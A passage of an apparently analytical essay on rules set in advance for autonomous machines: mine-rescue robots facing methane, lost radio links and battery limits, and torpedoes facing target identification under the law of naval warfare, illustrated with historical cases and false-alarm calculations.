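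One wrong setting gave the supervisor too many reports to check. DARPA had specified a carbon dioxide level of 3,000 parts per million for its gas-filled rooms. CERBERUS set its detectors to 1,500, hoping to notice leaks from further away, and one robot sent 30 gas reports in five minutes. The supervisor was also controlling robots, and he scored no points between the 15th and the 33rd minute. In a real search, one of the unchecked reports could have been a survivor's signal.

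Reliability also varied from day to day, so a planner who had seen only one good run could expect too much of the next. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) records that team CoSTAR found 55 per cent of the objects in its one normal 30-minute preliminary run. In the final, the robots' locomotion systems failed and the team scored 13 out of 40.

### Approval for explosive atmospheres

The first rule is that a rescue robot must be protected against igniting methane before it leaves the surface, because the worst thing it could do is set off an explosion. Methane explodes at concentrations of roughly 5 to 15 per cent in air, and a spark from an ordinary motor, switch or battery can ignite it. The explosion could kill the survivors, the rescuers behind the robot and anyone at the entrance.

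In the United States, electrical equipment for gassy mines needs approval from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) under regulations called Part 18. Equipment that meets them is called "permissible". *Robotics Technology in Mine Disaster Reconnaissance, Rescue and Recovery* (Trevits, Patts and Luxbacher, 2018) reported that V2, a robot that MSHA approved in February 2004, was still the only permissible robot in the country. V2 has explosion-proof motors, stands about 1.3 metres tall and weighs over 540 kilograms.

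Much of that bulk is there for safety. CRASAR's *China and West Virginia* (2010) notes that protecting V2 against ignition made it much bigger and heavier. Trevits and colleagues describe two smaller robots that the government paid for after Sago. The Gemini-Scout could climb over rubble and the Snake Robot could go down a borehole ten centimetres wide, but neither was permissible. The engineers warned that making them permissible would take away much of the speed or small size that made them attractive.

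The American rules have since become a little easier to meet. MSHA's *Testing, Evaluation, and Approval of Electric Motor-Driven Mine Equipment and Accessories* (2024), which took effect on 9 January 2025, lets manufacturers build to any of eight voluntary standards instead of MSHA's own technical requirements, although MSHA has not changed the approval process. The new rule may help a company that already builds to one of those standards. It doesn't make explosion-proof housings lighter or enlarge the tiny market, which Trevits and colleagues also blamed for the uncertain future of their prototypes.

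The European Union's ATEX directive, 2014/34/EU, requires mining equipment in category M1 to stay safe while it keeps running in an explosive atmosphere. For equipment in category M2, operators must be able to cut the power when such an atmosphere forms. An M1 robot can therefore continue through gas to reach a survivor, while an M2 robot has to leave before the gas builds up or shut down where it is. The two need different rules for retreat even if they carry the same sensors.

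Rescuers have also used unapproved robots. Murphy's team took small ones into the Midas gold mine in 2007, where methane was not a concern, and into Crandall Canyon, where air tests had found no significant amount of it. That was reasonable for a robot that would stay near the borehole. But Trevits and colleagues point out that a borehole sample represents only the air close by. A clean sample does not show that the air is safe 300 metres down a tunnel, so the directive should confine an unapproved robot to air that people have tested, or make it keep testing as it goes.

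### Gas limits for entry and retreat

Even an approved robot needs gas limits, since its protection can fail if a rock cracks a housing. US rules require crews doing ordinary work in coal mines to switch off electrical equipment at 1 per cent methane and to withdraw at 1.5 per cent. A directive for a robot without M1-type protection could use the same limits. It would forbid the robot to enter air above 1 per cent methane, and require it to turn back when the reading reaches 1 per cent and shut off its power at 1.5 per cent, well below the 5 per cent at which methane can explode.

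The methane level at which a robot turns back must be far enough below the level at which it cuts power to give it time to get out. If methane along the route rises by 0.02 percentage points a minute, a robot that turns back at 1 per cent has 25 minutes before it must cut power at 1.5 per cent. That is enough for a journey of 17 minutes but not for one of half an hour. If the readings rise faster than the planners assumed, the robot should shut down at the point on its route where it recorded the cleanest air.

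Sandia National Laboratories changed the Gemini-Scout's software so that the robot would power down in high methane. This is the right safe end state for a machine that might cause an explosion, but a survivor beside the robot would lose its light and voice link, and the robot might block the way out.

Methane readings can also be wrong. A common type of detector burns a little of the gas it samples, so it reads too low when oxygen is scarce, as it often is after an explosion. Under the directive, a low methane reading should therefore count as unknown whenever the oxygen reading is below the detector's minimum. One expert in the interview study also warned that a drone's propellers can change the gas concentration around it. These errors put people at risk because rescuers can use a robot's readings to judge when it is safe to enter, as NIOSH's *MSHA Media Event Highlights Mine Rescue Capabilities*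 explains.

### Movement through the mine and near people

A robot can make a damaged mine worse by touching it. For the final of its Subterranean Challenge, DARPA hid a mechanism that closed an opening after a robot had stepped in, and another that dropped an object from the ceiling when a robot passed. In a real mine, the roof can fall without any such mechanism. The directive should forbid the robot to touch roof supports or push debris unless a person looking at its camera image has ordered it to.

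The same applies to doors. Ventilation doors and the barricades miners build against smoke control where bad air goes, and opening one can feed a fire or poison the people behind it. V2 has an arm that could open one. A robot out of contact should photograph a closed door, listen at it, mark it on the map and leave it shut.

Limits on where a robot may go must include height. Eighteen minutes before the end of the final, CERBERUS launched a flying robot to search the upper part of a cave. The robot instead explored the space above the team's own starting area, because the software had no way to mark that space as off limits. A safety pilot had to land it, but would not have been within reach of a robot beyond a rockfall.

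A robot can be too cautious about where it walks. In its first preliminary run, CERBERUS set its robots' path planner conservatively, and one robot did not take a short flight of stairs until the supervisor told it where to go. Another caught a foot in a railway track, pulled against it and shut itself down. Each robot ran two planning programs, one to propose places to explore and the other to check whether the robot could walk there. In the final, the second program correctly rejected a gap that was too narrow, but it didn't pass the result back to the first, which kept proposing the same gap. A robot that works alone needs a program that can reject routes, and it must also stop proposing the routes that program has rejected.

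A 540-kilogram robot on tracks is heavy enough to crush a hand or a leg before its operator notices anything, and a man covered in dust looks much like the rubble around him. The robot should slow to a crawl within a few metres of anything warm or person-shaped, stop about a metre away and lock its arm, even if the evidence is faint. Twenty false alarms at half a minute each would use ten minutes of battery, which is acceptable if it keeps the robot from driving over someone. But reporting every faint sign would overload the supervisor, as the gas alarms did, so the robot should need stronger evidence to send a report than to slow down.

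### Finding someone, and finding nobody

One of the rescuers in the interview study wanted simple instructions for a robot on its own: "If it finds a person, return immediately." He would have given the same order for a fire or an explosive. This is the right rule for a single robot with no radio link, because the survivor's main problem is that nobody knows where he is, though it seems harsh to a survivor who sees the robot arrive and then leave. The robots in the final estimated their own position with average errors of 0.2 to 1.8 metres, so a report from such a robot would lead rescuers to the right spot.

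Before it leaves a survivor to report back, the robot can play a recorded message saying that rescuers now know where to come, measure the air, take a picture and leave a light or radio beacon. The message should tell the survivor not to follow, since the robot may be about to drive through air that he cannot breathe. The robot needs to go back only as far as the nearest point with a signal. If radio reaches 150 metres into the mine and the survivor is at 300, a robot moving at 0.3 metres a second can report in a little over eight minutes. If the robot still has a link when it finds the survivor, it should stay so that a doctor can talk to him.

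Rules set in advance should forbid a robot from dragging a trapped miner out on its own, because no sensor on these robots can tell whether he has a broken back. V2's arm can pull about 90 kilograms, and International Coal News suggested that the robot might save a life by dragging a miner to safety. Dragging might be justified if a person watching live video decided that fire would reach the miner before rescuers did.

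The expert who wanted this return rule was not asking for a robot that makes its own decisions. Another participant's view of robots was "data—yes, decision-making—no", and a third wanted to control the robot himself unless he was desperate. Returning on a fixed trigger fits these views quite well, because people choose the trigger beforehand and make the next decision after the robot returns.

More often the robot will find nobody, and this is where it can do harm by omission. Suppose rescuers think there is a 20 per cent chance that someone is alive in a side tunnel, and the robot would detect a living person there 60 per cent of the time. If it reports nothing, the chance that someone is there falls to

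*(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 9 per cent.*

That is still about one chance in 11, and few rescuers would stop searching at those odds. A second search with the same detection rate would reduce the chance to below 4 per cent, but only if its errors are independent of those in the first. A second camera would also miss a man behind a barricade, so the second search should use a different method, such as listening.

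The robot should therefore never report an area as empty. It should report which parts it covered, with which sensors and from what distance, and mark everything else as unsearched. At Liushenyu, the command centre had people search areas a second time to make sure they missed nobody.

Liushenyu also shows why a robot must not stop when it has accounted for everyone on a list. The mine's notice board showed 124 people underground, but the true number was 247. A robot ordered to search until it found everyone on the board could have stopped with 123 people unaccounted for. The mine's plans did not match its tunnels, according to the Hong Kong newspaper am730, and some workers carried no location cards. The directive can let the robot use lists and plans to decide where to look first, but only the people in charge should decide when to end the search.

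### Loss of the radio link, and when to turn back

Planners have to expect the link to the robot to fail. The Robot Report describes an American mine that collapsed just after everyone had got out. Its radio system had too little capacity for a robot, and no longer worked after the collapse anyway. Trevits and colleagues controlled the Gemini-Scout by radio over about 150 metres in a working coal mine and 335 metres in a straight, flat tunnel. Fibre-optic cable extended its range to almost 800 metres, but cable snags on debris, and the V2 robot can cut its own by driving over it.

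Some robots carry small radio relays and drop them as they go. CERBERUS had eight in the final and used only three, partly because its supervisor was too busy to decide where to put them. A simple rule set in advance, such as dropping a relay whenever the signal falls below a fixed strength, would have spared him the decision.

The worst failure of the final happened out of radio range. An obstacle blocked one robot's path, so it began to retrace its steps, but the obstacle blocked that way too. Only the supervisor could cancel the retreat. He had no connection to the robot and didn't realise that it was still working, so it stood there for the rest of the run and was operational for only 31 per cent of its 57 minutes on the course. A second robot got stuck in much the same way but within range, and the supervisor freed it. A robot that is out of contact should therefore not be allowed to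 run any action that only a human can cancel, and this rule is easy to check before any mission. After a few minutes without progress, the robot should give up the route and try another by itself.

In *A Campaign in Autonomous Mine Mapping*, Baker, Morris and colleagues describe a robot they built that explored the abandoned Mathies coal mine near Pittsburgh without communications on eight successful deployments. They considered a reliable way to recover from failure essential. Because an abandoned mine has no fire and no survivors to find, the deployments are stronger evidence that the robot can navigate a mine than that it can help in a rescue.

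A robot without a link also needs a rule for turning back that it can check against its own battery and odometer. Suppose the battery lasts 90 minutes and the search area begins 300 metres in. At 0.3 metres a second, the robot needs 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes, to get there and the same to return. That speed is realistic, since the four walking robots in the final averaged between 0.23 and 0.32 metres a second over their operating time. The directive requires the robot to reserve enough battery for 1.5 times the return time, which is 25 minutes.

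*time to search = 90 − 17 − 25 = 48 minutes*

The 25 minutes cover the return trip with about eight minutes to spare. That is still enough if the robot slows to 0.2 metres a second on the way back. If rubble halves its speed, it will stop 75 metres short of the entrance, which is probably still close enough to transmit what it found.

The robot has to keep recalculating its reserve, because searching takes it further in. If it is 390 metres from the entrance, the return takes almost 22 minutes and the reserve grows to over 32, so the search has to end after about 41 minutes instead of 48. At 648 metres, no time is left to search. The three tunnels where rescuers hoped to find the missing at Liushenyu were each about a kilometre long, so under this rule the robot could not have reached the far end of any of them.

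CERBERUS used a simpler version, in which the supervisor gave each robot 5 to 13 minutes to explore and the same time to return, with no extra reserve. Tranzatto and colleagues believe these short trips worked better than long ones would have, because the supervisor got frequent updates and could redirect the robots. They had no second run for comparison, but short trips would also limit how long a find goes unreported. One of the mine rescuers preferred to give the robot a destination and no time limit. A robot can be given both a destination and a time limit, as long as the battery rule takes priority when they conflict.

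Rescuers also need a limit on how long they wait for the robot. Another rescuer complained that robots are slow, that time is short and that he has to put "boots on the ground". He mentioned 96 hours, which is how long US rules require an underground refuge to supply breathable air. If a team waits at its base for a robot that is stuck behind an obstacle, the rescue takes longer than it would have without the robot. The directive should state when the robot is overdue and what the team will do then.

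### When to abandon the robot

Devitt's directive has a heading for the retrieval of damaged machines. For a mine robot, the rule can be that nobody enters the mine just to retrieve it. The science journalist Larry Greenemeier calls such robots expendable if there is another cave-in, and that is most of their advantage over people. The advantage is lost if a team risks a cave-in to recover an expensive machine. Planners should settle this before a rescue begins, when the robot's owner is not there to influence the decision.

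The robot also has to recognise when it can no longer get back, which can be when every known route has failed or the remaining battery no longer covers the shortest one. It should then use its remaining power to get out of people's way. V2 takes up more than a square metre of floor and weighs 540 kilograms, which no rescue team can lift aside in a narrow tunnel while wearing breathing apparatus. The robot should go to the nearest wide place, off the rails and clear of doors, and release its brakes so that people can push it. If it has found someone, it should first drive towards the radio signal for as long as it can, even if that means stopping in a worse place.

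After stopping, a robot approved for use in explosive gas can leave a beacon running and keep listening for voices. Any other robot has to disconnect its battery, because methane can collect around it hours later, when rescuers may be in the same tunnel. Before doing so, it should save its map and recordings in case someone comes across it on the way to a survivor.

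## Torpedoes: which ship may be attacked, and whether the weapon can tell

Devitt's phrase "smart torpedoes sent to disable a ship" suggests that a person has already chosen the ship. But a crew can also program a torpedo to search for a ship that fits a description, and launch it before anyone has chosen a particular ship. The same torpedo may be able to do both, and the risk of hitting the wrong ship depends largely on which use the commander has authorised.

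### Three ways to choose the target

Suppose a submarine has followed an enemy frigate for six hours. Its crew have recorded the frigate's propeller noise, seen the ship through the periscope and plotted its course. They fire from eight kilometres away, and at 50 knots the torpedo arrives in about five minutes. The crew have already identified the ship, so the torpedo only has to find a ship close to where they expect one. It can still hit the wrong target if another vessel crosses its path, or if it loses the frigate and picks up something else.

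Suppose instead that the commander closes an area of sea and orders the torpedo to attack any frigate of a certain class inside it. Nobody has seen the ship it will hit. The weapon has to recognise the class, and the commander has to be right that only the enemy uses it. In the Falklands War of 1982, Britain and Argentina both had Type 42 destroyers, so a weapon that recognised the class perfectly could have sunk a ship on its own side. An order can be narrower. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, describe weapons programmed to attack only the distinct signature (the pattern of sound, magnetism or pressure a ship gives off) of a class or of a single hull.

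The riskiest order is to attack any ship that matches a stored signature, wherever and whenever the weapon meets it. A torpedo with this order is much like a mine, and navies have had such weapons for decades. The American CAPTOR, in use since 1979, is a moored device that listens for enemy submarines and releases a torpedo at them. The US Navy also has a mobile mine that travels to a chosen place and waits there for a specified surface target, according to Nasu and Letts (2020) in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*.

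An attack on the tracked frigate puts perhaps one or two other ships at risk. The closed-area order endangers every ship inside the area, and the open-ended order endangers every ship that passes while the weapon is active. The information behind the order is minutes old for the frigate and weeks old for a weapon that lies in wait. Devitt's phrase fits the tracked frigate best, and the reasons her example is uncontroversial apply much less to the other two orders.

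### Whether a torpedo can disable a ship without sinking it

"Disable" suggests leaving a ship afloat but unable to move or fight. Designers of heavy torpedoes usually aim to do more damage than that, and many of these weapons explode beneath the hull, where the expanding gas lifts the ship and can break its keel. A torpedo that homes on propeller noise is more likely to hit the stern, which may leave the ship afloat without propulsion, but a commander can't count on this. On 20 September 1943, German submarines used acoustic torpedoes against two escorts in the same Atlantic convoy battle. The British frigate Lagan lost her stern and reached port under tow, but the Canadian destroyer St. Croix sank. In 1982, two torpedo hits sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano, and 323 men died.

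Schmitt and Goddard suggest that an underwater vehicle might stop a ship by damaging its propellers. They have in mind an enemy merchant ship with civilians aboard that is evading capture, or a neutral ship breaking a blockade. If such a vehicle were available and practical, they argue, the attacker would have to use it instead of a weapon likely to harm more civilians. This is a reasonable reading of the duty to take precautions, but it supports building a very different machine from a torpedo carrying some 300 kilograms of explosive.

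The duty to choose the less harmful weapon protects civilians, so it does not require a navy to spare an enemy warship. A directive can still state that the aim is to disable the ship, but whoever approves it should assume that the ship will sink with people aboard, and a commander should send a torpedo only if they would authorise that sinking.

### What makes the sea look favourable

The philosophers Sparrow and Lucas (2016) point out in *When Robots Rule the Waves?* that an attacker usually cannot strike some of the people on a ship without endangering everyone aboard, so the ethics and law of naval war focus on the ship. A torpedo therefore never has to identify a particular person as a soldier or a civilian. Enemy warships are lawful targets in an armed conflict unless they have surrendered or are in neutral waters. The sea also has fewer people and less varied terrain than land, and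 Sparrow and Lucas think radar and sonar distinguish military from civilian vessels better than land sensors distinguish fighters from civilians.

Schmitt and Goddard give the example of enemy warships escorting enemy merchant ships far out at sea. All of these ships are lawful targets, because a merchant ship that sails under enemy escort loses its protection. A weapon sent against the convoy therefore doesn't need to tell one ship from another, provided that no other vessel is close by.

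These advantages are greatest when the target is a submarine, because civilian submarines are few and mostly work around oil rigs and seabed cables. Sparrow and Lucas caution against taking the lack of great international protest over CAPTOR as a sign that the world accepts such weapons. They point out that CAPTOR is fixed in place and has not yet killed any civilians, and that the crews of surface ships have little to fear from an anti-submarine weapon. None of these reasons for calm would hold for a torpedo that roamed in search of surface ships. Sparrow and Lucas also think merchant crews might refuse to sail where such weapons operate, even if the chance of a mistaken attack were tiny.

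The low average density of people at sea can also mislead planners, because ships gather in straits and near ports. Trade continues during a war, and a navy trying to stop enemy warships will often wait for them where merchant ships also have to pass. Schmitt and Goddard note that lawyers reviewing a new weapon may take into account that civilians are absent from much of the sea. But a weapon that passes review on this basis can still be unlawful to use in a busy sea lane.

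### Which ships may be attacked

The usual reference is the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994). It is not binding, as the ICRC notes, but experts and officials from 24 countries helped to draft it and many navies have drawn on it. Its rules are the same for submarines and surface ships. Attackers may strike only military objectives, defined as objects that make an effective contribution to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising the object must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An enemy warship meets the first condition by its nature, but a merchant ship is civilian unless its use or conduct changes that.

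The manual exempts several classes of enemy vessel from attack:

- hospital ships, and small craft used for coastal rescue
- ships with an agreed safe conduct, such as those carrying prisoners of war or relief supplies
- passenger ships that carry only civilian passengers
- ships on religious, charitable or non-military scientific missions, and those carrying specially protected cultural property
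- small coastal fishing and trading boats
- ships used only to deal with pollution
- lifeboats, life rafts and any ship that has surrendered

The exemption lasts only while the ship keeps to its normal role, submits to inspection and doesn't deliberately get in the way of the fighting. A ship that breaks these conditions does not automatically become a target. Before attacking a hospital ship, an attacker must warn it, give it a reasonable time to comply where appropriate, and find that there is no way to divert, capture or otherwise control it. A torpedo cannot issue a warning or wait for an answer, so a directive should forbid the weapon from attacking any exempt ship and leave any exceptions for people to decide.

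Schmitt and Goddard write that an enemy merchant ship can lose its protection by carrying troops, gathering intelligence, cutting undersea cables for the enemy, sailing in a convoy under enemy escort or carrying weapons that could threaten a warship. It can also become a target by refusing an order to stop or resisting a search. Neutral merchant ships have stronger protection, but they too can lose it by taking part in the fighting or serving the enemy's forces. A 1936 agreement that still binds 51 states forbids warships and submarines to sink a merchant ship before its passengers and crew are in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists a search.

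Almost none of this conduct is audible. A freighter sounds much the same whether it carries tractors or tanks, and a torpedo cannot order it to stop. Nasu and Letts also ask how an autonomous system could make these judgements, and Sparrow and Lucas consider such a system poorly suited to making them. A pre-set directive should therefore not allow a torpedo to select a merchant ship as its target. A commander may still send a torpedo at a particular merchant ship after deciding, from other evidence, that the ship has become a military objective.

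Many lawyers now also consult *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, whose second edition the US Naval War College published in 2025. It is meant to state only existing law, and some of its supporters think the San Remo drafters went beyond that. A Defense One article (2023) gives the example of special protection for ships engaged in protecting the marine environment. Fink (2025), in *The Newport Manual*, calls the San Remo Manual authoritative but partly outdated and finds that the two manuals differ on when an attacker may target passenger ships. The San Remo Manual is being revised, and experts held a first meeting in September 2025 (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, *San Remo Manual update process launched at the Institute*).

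The Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), by James Kraska, one of the manual's authors, discusses whether an object can become a target by sustaining the enemy's war effort. That test could cover a tanker whose oil pays for the war. Sonar cannot trace the revenue from a cargo, so this dispute is another reason to let people decide whether to attack merchant ships. Where the two manuals disagree, a directive should follow whichever protects more ships. This would restrict commanders little, because a commander who needs the wider permission can still use it to approve a single named target.

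Kraska reports that, according to the manual's new edition, Russia's exclusion zone in the Sea of Azov and northern Black Sea did not release Russia from its duty to spare civilian and neutral ships there. Closing an area can reduce the number of innocent ships inside, but a ship does not become a lawful target by ignoring the closure. An order to "attack any ship in the zone" is therefore unlawful unless the commander has good reason to believe that every ship the weapon could encounter there is a lawful target.

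Schmitt and Goddard apply the same reasoning to a weapon that monitors a shipping lane used by both warships and civilian vessels. If it attacks whatever passes, its use is unlawful, even though it might sink a warship. They add that the law allows a weapon that can't tell ships apart, but not its use where it is likely to meet and attack both kinds. Nasu and Letts reach the same conclusion, but they cite Schmitt and Goddard for it, so the finding is not independent.

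### Surrender and doubt

A torpedo cannot detect a signal light or a lowered flag, so a ship that surrenders after launch is a hard case. Schmitt and Goddard expect few legal problems, since a surrender has to be evident to the other side and the United States holds that forces need to accept a surrender only when feasible. But if operators can still redirect or recall the weapon, they must do so.

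In discussing the ethics, Sparrow and Lucas call it a tragedy but not a crime if a submarine destroys a ship that surrenders after the submarine has fired. They are less sure when days pass between release and attack. They also think a ship too badly damaged to fight or even to signal surrender may no longer be a morally legitimate target, whatever the law allows. Planners can control the delay between release and attack. A surrender during a five-minute run would be very bad luck, but the owners of a weapon that waits for two weeks should foresee that it could still be searching for targets after a ceasefire.

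According to Schmitt and Goddard, a ship of uncertain status is presumed civilian under the San Remo text, but the US military's manual takes a different position. A torpedo cannot make that judgment itself, so someone has to decide how closely a ship must match the target criteria before the torpedo attacks. Schmitt and Goddard also describe a useful constraint that forbids an attack whenever another vessel that does not meet the criteria is within the warhead's destructive radius. This works only if the sensor detects the other vessel, and a sailing yacht may be hard to detect because it makes very little noise.

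### What a torpedo can sense

Torpedoes find ships mainly by sound. A passive seeker detects noise from engines and propellers, while an active one sends out pulses and measures the echoes. Some torpedoes follow a ship's wake, and others use the ship's magnetic field to trigger the explosion. These methods can show that a ship is large, fast or driven by a certain type of engine, but they give no direct evidence of its owner, cargo or orders. The marks that identify protected ships, such as a red cross on a white hull, are meant to be seen by people.

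Sound can also mislead a torpedo. Schmitt and Goddard note that temperature, salinity and depth affect sensors, so a signature recorded in cold, deep water may look different in a warm strait. An enemy can also imitate a signature. Sweden and Finland already use uncrewed craft that reproduce the sound and magnetism of larger ships to set off mines, and similar craft could draw in a torpedo. If the decoy only makes the torpedo hit empty water, the side that fired it loses an expensive weapon. The greater danger is that the torpedo passes the decoy, resumes its search and finds a third ship.

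The law of naval warfare has also long allowed a warship to fly a false flag until it attacks, though it may not pose as a hospital ship. Many civilian ships broadcast their name and position by radio, but a torpedo under water cannot receive the signal, and a crew can switch the transmitter off or enter false details. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes a Chinese maritime militia made up of fishing vessels. Coastal fishing boats are protected unless they form part of the enemy's naval force, but a militia boat may have the same hull and engine as a protected one. A directive that let a torpedo identify militia boats by sound and attack them would therefore put the whole fishing fleet at risk.

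Neutral warships are harder to exclude from attack than neutral freighters. Sparrow and Lucas say that a system may have to consider where a warship has been and how it is behaving to identify it as neutral. They mention limiting attacks to ships that are firing weapons, which would protect most neutrals but make the weapon useless for an ambush.

Sparrow and Lucas also consider a system that asks a person whenever the risk of a mistake passes a threshold. The system would have to estimate its own risk of error, which may be no easier than identifying the ship, and a submarine's crew may be unwilling to reveal their position by communicating. However, Sparrow and Lucas argue that an uncrewed craft may have to take more precautions than a crewed one because it has no crew to lose. It could use active sonar, release a sensor buoy or surface for a better look. A torpedo can do little of this,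 so the crew have to check the target before they fire.

### Four mistakes at sea

In December 1988, an American F/A-18 fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile at a target on a test range near Hawaii. The missile instead locked on to the Jagvivek, an Indian merchant ship that had strayed into the area, and hit it, killing a crew member. The missile carried a dummy warhead, and a live one would probably have caused much greater losses. The navy had published a warning to shipping, but by the usual account the Jagvivek had sailed before receiving it. The planners had closed the range but didn't know that a ship had entered it, and the missile couldn't distinguish a freighter from its target. A torpedo set to attack the first ship it finds in a closed area could fail in the same way, so somebody has to search the area shortly before the launch.

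On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine naval aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at a group of British ships, hoping to hit an aircraft carrier. British warships fired clouds of metal strips to confuse the missiles' radar, and most accounts hold that this diverted them towards the Atlantic Conveyor, a requisitioned container ship with no such defence. It burned out and later sank, and twelve men died. The ship was carrying military helicopters and supplies, so it was a lawful target, though not the intended one. The missiles would also have hit a neutral freighter in the same position. The risk of hitting the wrong ship is at least as great with torpedoes, because many of them turn and search again after losing a target. A directive for a torpedo sent after a named ship should forbid it to accept a new target outside a narrow area around the old one.

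The US Navy withdrew its anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile in the 1990s. The missile could fly about 460 kilometres and search for its target on arrival. In the half hour or so that the flight took, a warship at 30 knots could move 28 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 2,400 square kilometres. People aiming the missile therefore had trouble knowing which ships it would find. That difficulty was probably one of the main reasons for the withdrawal, though the end of the Cold War had also removed most of the targets.

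A torpedo is so slow that the same problem arises at much shorter range. At 50 knots it needs 26 minutes to cover 40 kilometres, and by then the warship could be anywhere within about 1,800 square kilometres. From eight kilometres the area is only about 70 square kilometres, because it grows with the square of the delay. A wire or other link that lets the crew update the target's position removes much of this uncertainty while it works.

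These three weapons were missiles, which use radar in the air and usually pass a ship within seconds. A torpedo's sonar has a shorter range and works in worse conditions, but the torpedo has more time to listen. The lessons about empty areas, decoys and old information still apply to torpedoes because they don't depend on the sensor, but the missiles' error rates don't apply.

The closest historical warning is the 1945 sinking of the Japanese ship Awa Maru, in which a human chose the target and the torpedoes were ordinary. The United States had promised safe passage to the ship, which had carried relief supplies for prisoners. The American submarine Queenfish met it in fog, and her captain mistook the radar contact for a destroyer. The torpedoes killed about 2,000 people. Kraska's summary calls the sinking negligent, though it gives the year as 1944. American headquarters had broadcast the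 ship's route, but the captain either had not seen the messages or had not connected them with the ship in front of him. A torpedo searching on its own always has similarly limited information about the ships it detects, and it cannot connect a ship with a promise of safe passage after launch. The people who prepare it should therefore mark the routes of protected ships as forbidden areas beforehand.

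### How traffic changes the odds

As with the anti-tank drone flown at night, emptier surroundings can help a torpedo more than a better sensor. Suppose a torpedo can reach one enemy warship and 200 other ships. Its sensor detects the warship 95 per cent of the time and has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. If it examined every ship once, the share of correct alarms would be

*0.95 / (0.95 + 200 × 0.01) = 0.95 / 2.95 ≈ 32 per cent.*

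About two alarms in three would point at the wrong ship. If the commander restricts the torpedo to an area that holds the warship and only four other ships, the share becomes

*0.95 / (0.95 + 4 × 0.01) = 0.95 / 0.99 ≈ 96 per cent.*

The sensor is the same in both cases, but the base rate rises from one target among 201 ships to one among five.

A torpedo has only one warhead, so it attacks at the first alarm and never examines the remaining ships. If it meets the ships in random order, the chance that it attacks a wrong one is somewhat lower than the share of false alarms would suggest:

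| Other ships in reach | False alarm rate | Alarms that are correct | Chance of attacking a wrong ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 32% | 58% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 49% | 38% |
| 200 | 0.02% | 96% | 2% |
| 4 | 1% | 96% | 2% |

Halving the false alarm rate still leaves more than a one in three chance of attacking a wrong ship. Engineers would have to make the sensor 50 times better at rejecting other ships to match the effect of the smaller area. Improving its ability to detect the warship would hardly help, because even a sensor that never missed the warship would raise the share of correct alarms only from 32 to 33 per cent.

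A longer permission makes false alarms more likely because more ships enter the area. If the smaller area is about 18 kilometres across, a merchant ship at 15 knots crosses it in 40 minutes. If four are inside at any moment, six more enter every hour. A torpedo or waiting weapon with a one-hour permission could therefore meet ten other ships, and 90 per cent of its alarms would be correct. With a six-hour permission it could meet 40, and only 70 per cent would be correct. The figure of 96 per cent holds only for a permission of a few minutes, unless somebody keeps other ships out.

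The calculation also assumes that the warship is in the area. If the planners are only 50 per cent sure that it is, 92 per cent of the alarms will be correct on average. If they are 10 per cent sure, the figure falls to 70 per cent. If the warship has left, every alarm is false. A smaller area is easier for the warship to leave, so a commander can't keep shrinking it without better information about where the ship is. At some point it becomes simpler to track the ship and name it as the target.

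The false alarm rate will also vary from ship to ship. One of the four could be a ferry with engines like the warship's, which sets off a false alarm half the time. The share of correct alarms would then fall to 64 per cent, even though the sensor still performs as well as its makers claimed against the other three. A false alarm rate averaged over all the world's shipping would hide this problem, so planners should find out which ships normally use the area and test the sensor on recordings of those most similar to the warship.

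Testers must also say whether the 1 per cent applies to each ship or to each look at a ship, because a torpedo may examine the same vessel many times as it approaches. If a ship gets 20 looks and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 1 per cent to 18 per cent. With four other ships in the area, only about 58 per cent of alarms would be correct, even if the repeated looks made the torpedo certain to detect the warship. Requiring several matches in a row before an attack would reduce these errors, but it would not protect the ferry, which sounds like the warship every time.

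## Torpedoes: limits on the run, and what is owed to survivors

Navies were setting rules for torpedoes in advance long before anyone called a weapon autonomous. A torpedo of 1900 had no link to the crew that fired it, so before launch they had to set the weapon itself for what it should do or avoid. International law has required one of these limits since 1907.

### The rule of 1907

Article 1 of Hague Convention VIII, in the official text published by the US State Department, forbids "torpedoes which do not become harmless when they have missed their mark". The rest of the convention is about mines, and a torpedo that misses, runs out of fuel and floats with a live warhead is in effect a drifting mine. Both sides had laid many contact mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and China told the 1907 conference that loose mines had killed hundreds of its people after the war.

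The convention binds only if every state in the war has joined it, and Haines's *1907 Hague Convention VIII* (2014) finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since. Haines concludes that it nevertheless influenced the customary law on sea mines. The torpedo rule also appears, in slightly different words, in the San Remo Manual, whose chapter on weapons is online as *Methods and means of warfare at sea* (2010). The manual requires torpedoes to sink or otherwise become harmless "when they have completed their run".

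The difference between the Hague and San Remo wordings hardly mattered for a torpedo that ran straight and passed its target once. A homing torpedo can miss, turn and search again. The Hague wording arguably requires it to become harmless after the first miss, whereas the San Remo wording lets it continue until its run ends. Nasu and Letts consider it uncertain when a self-guided weapon has missed or finished its run. A directive can settle this by setting numerical limits. If it allows two attempts or eight minutes, whichever comes first, the torpedo can apply the limit with a counter and a clock.

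### Four limits and the accidents they guard against

One of the four kinds of limit that torpedoes commonly carry is a minimum run, during which the warhead stays safe so that a faulty detonator can't sink the ship that fired it. Early explosions were common enough to make this worthwhile. The limit doesn't protect the crew from an enemy who notices the explosion, however. On 14 September 1939 the German submarine U-39 attacked the British carrier Ark Royal, and by most accounts its torpedoes exploded before they reached her. They were too far away to damage U-39, but the carrier's escorts hunted the submarine down and sank it.

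Depth limits keep a homing torpedo away from friendly vessels. An anti-submarine torpedo can have a minimum depth so that it doesn't climb towards a friendly ship, and an anti-ship torpedo can have a maximum depth so that it doesn't dive towards the submarine that launched it. German crews who fired acoustic torpedoes in the Second World War had orders to dive and keep silent in case the weapon homed in on them. Historians have suspected that one or two missing boats were sunk by their own torpedoes, but there were no survivors to confirm it.

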